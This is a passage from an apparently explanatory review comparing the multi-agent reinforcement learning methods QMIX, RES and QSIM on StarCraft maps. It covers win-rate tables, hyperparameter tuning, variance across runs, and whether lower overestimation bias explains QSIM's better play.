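| 8m_vs_9m | 69.4% (8.4) | 84.4% (6.2) | 96.6% (2.2) |
| 10m_vs_11m | 76.0% (9.9) | 16.5% (24.7) | 97.9% (1.4) |
| MMM2 | 38.3% (27.9) | 72.4% (33.4) | 75.6% (8.4) |
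| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 15.0% (13.9) | 0.4% (32.1) | 57.1% (8.8) |

On MMM2, RES won nearly twice as often as QMIX, but on 10m_vs_11m it won less than a quarter as often. The team has ten units on both maps, so team size can't explain the reversal.

Tuning is a more likely reason. Pan and colleagues chose λ separately for different maps, using 0.01 for MMM2 and 0.05 for most of the others, and they did not test 10m_vs_11m. Li, Zhang and colleagues list no values of λ or β for RES. A value of λ that suits one map can be too small or too large for another, so the 16.5% may reflect a poor setting more than a flaw in the method. QSIM had an advantage because its designers compared values of κ on MMM2, one of the test maps.

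Five runs are also few when results vary this much. If we treat the medians as means, RES leads QMIX on MMM2 by 34 points with a standard error of about 19, so the lead could be luck. It trails QMIX on 10m_vs_11m by 60 points with a standard error of about 12, which is unlikely to be luck. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, RES has a median of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 32 points, so at least one run must have won a large share of its battles.

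QSIM did better than QMIX on all eight maps and varied much less between runs on most of them. On the hardest map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, RIIT, another improved version of QMIX, did better than QSIM, with 65.6%. Training stopped after one to five million steps, depending on the map, so the table partly measures how fast each method learns. QSIM's lead over QMIX was smaller on the newer StarCraft benchmark with random units and positions. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same action has less consistent effects there, which makes the embeddings noisier.

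### Whether lower bias explains better play

In predator-prey, the link between overestimation and poor performance is convincing, because pulling QMIX's estimates towards real returns stopped both the estimates from exploding and its performance from collapsing. RES also improved Weighted QMIX and QPLEX in the particle games, and it beat QMIX in StarCraft even without double estimators.

The StarCraft evidence is weaker because the errors there were much smaller. Li, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the actual discounted return from the estimated value on two maps, and QSIM had a lower error than QMIX on both. Both methods' errors fit on axes from −1 to 1 for MMM2 and from −1 to 2 for 10m_vs_11m. In the StarCraft setup that Fu and colleagues describe, an episode's rewards can total 20. An error of one point could still change a close decision, but it is far smaller than the exploding errors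 in predator-prey.

As in predator-prey, the measured error depends on how well the team plays. QSIM won more often on both maps, so better play may have caused some of the drop in error, rather than the reverse.

It is also unclear whether QSIM removes much maximization bias. Because its weights are divided by n, it can remove at most one agent's share of the bias in a plain sum with equal true values, which is a tenth in a team of ten. The exact share will differ in QMIX, whose mixing network isn't a plain sum. But much of the reduction in the target probably comes from averaging in actions that are truly worse, which lowers the target whether or not the greedy estimate is too high.

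The ablations fit this reading. Weighting all the near-greedy candidates equally improved performance over QMIX, and weighting them by similarity improved it further. But keeping only the most similar actions made QSIM worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the less similar actions smooth the target, so similarity weighting does more than filter out irrelevant actions.

Averaging over near-greedy actions may also help by reducing extrapolation error, which Li, Xie and Lu see as the main cause of wrong learning targets. If the team has never taken the greedy joint action, it may not have taken most of the near-greedy ones either, but it may have taken some of them often before one agent changed its preference. Including those in the average would base the target partly on recorded experience.

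A useful control would multiply QMIX's greedy next-state value by a constant chosen to make its targets as low, on average, as QSIM's. If this version played as well as QSIM, the lower targets would be enough to explain the gain, but if it played worse, the choice of joint actions and weights would matter beyond its effect on the average target. Neither the RES nor the QSIM experiments include this control.
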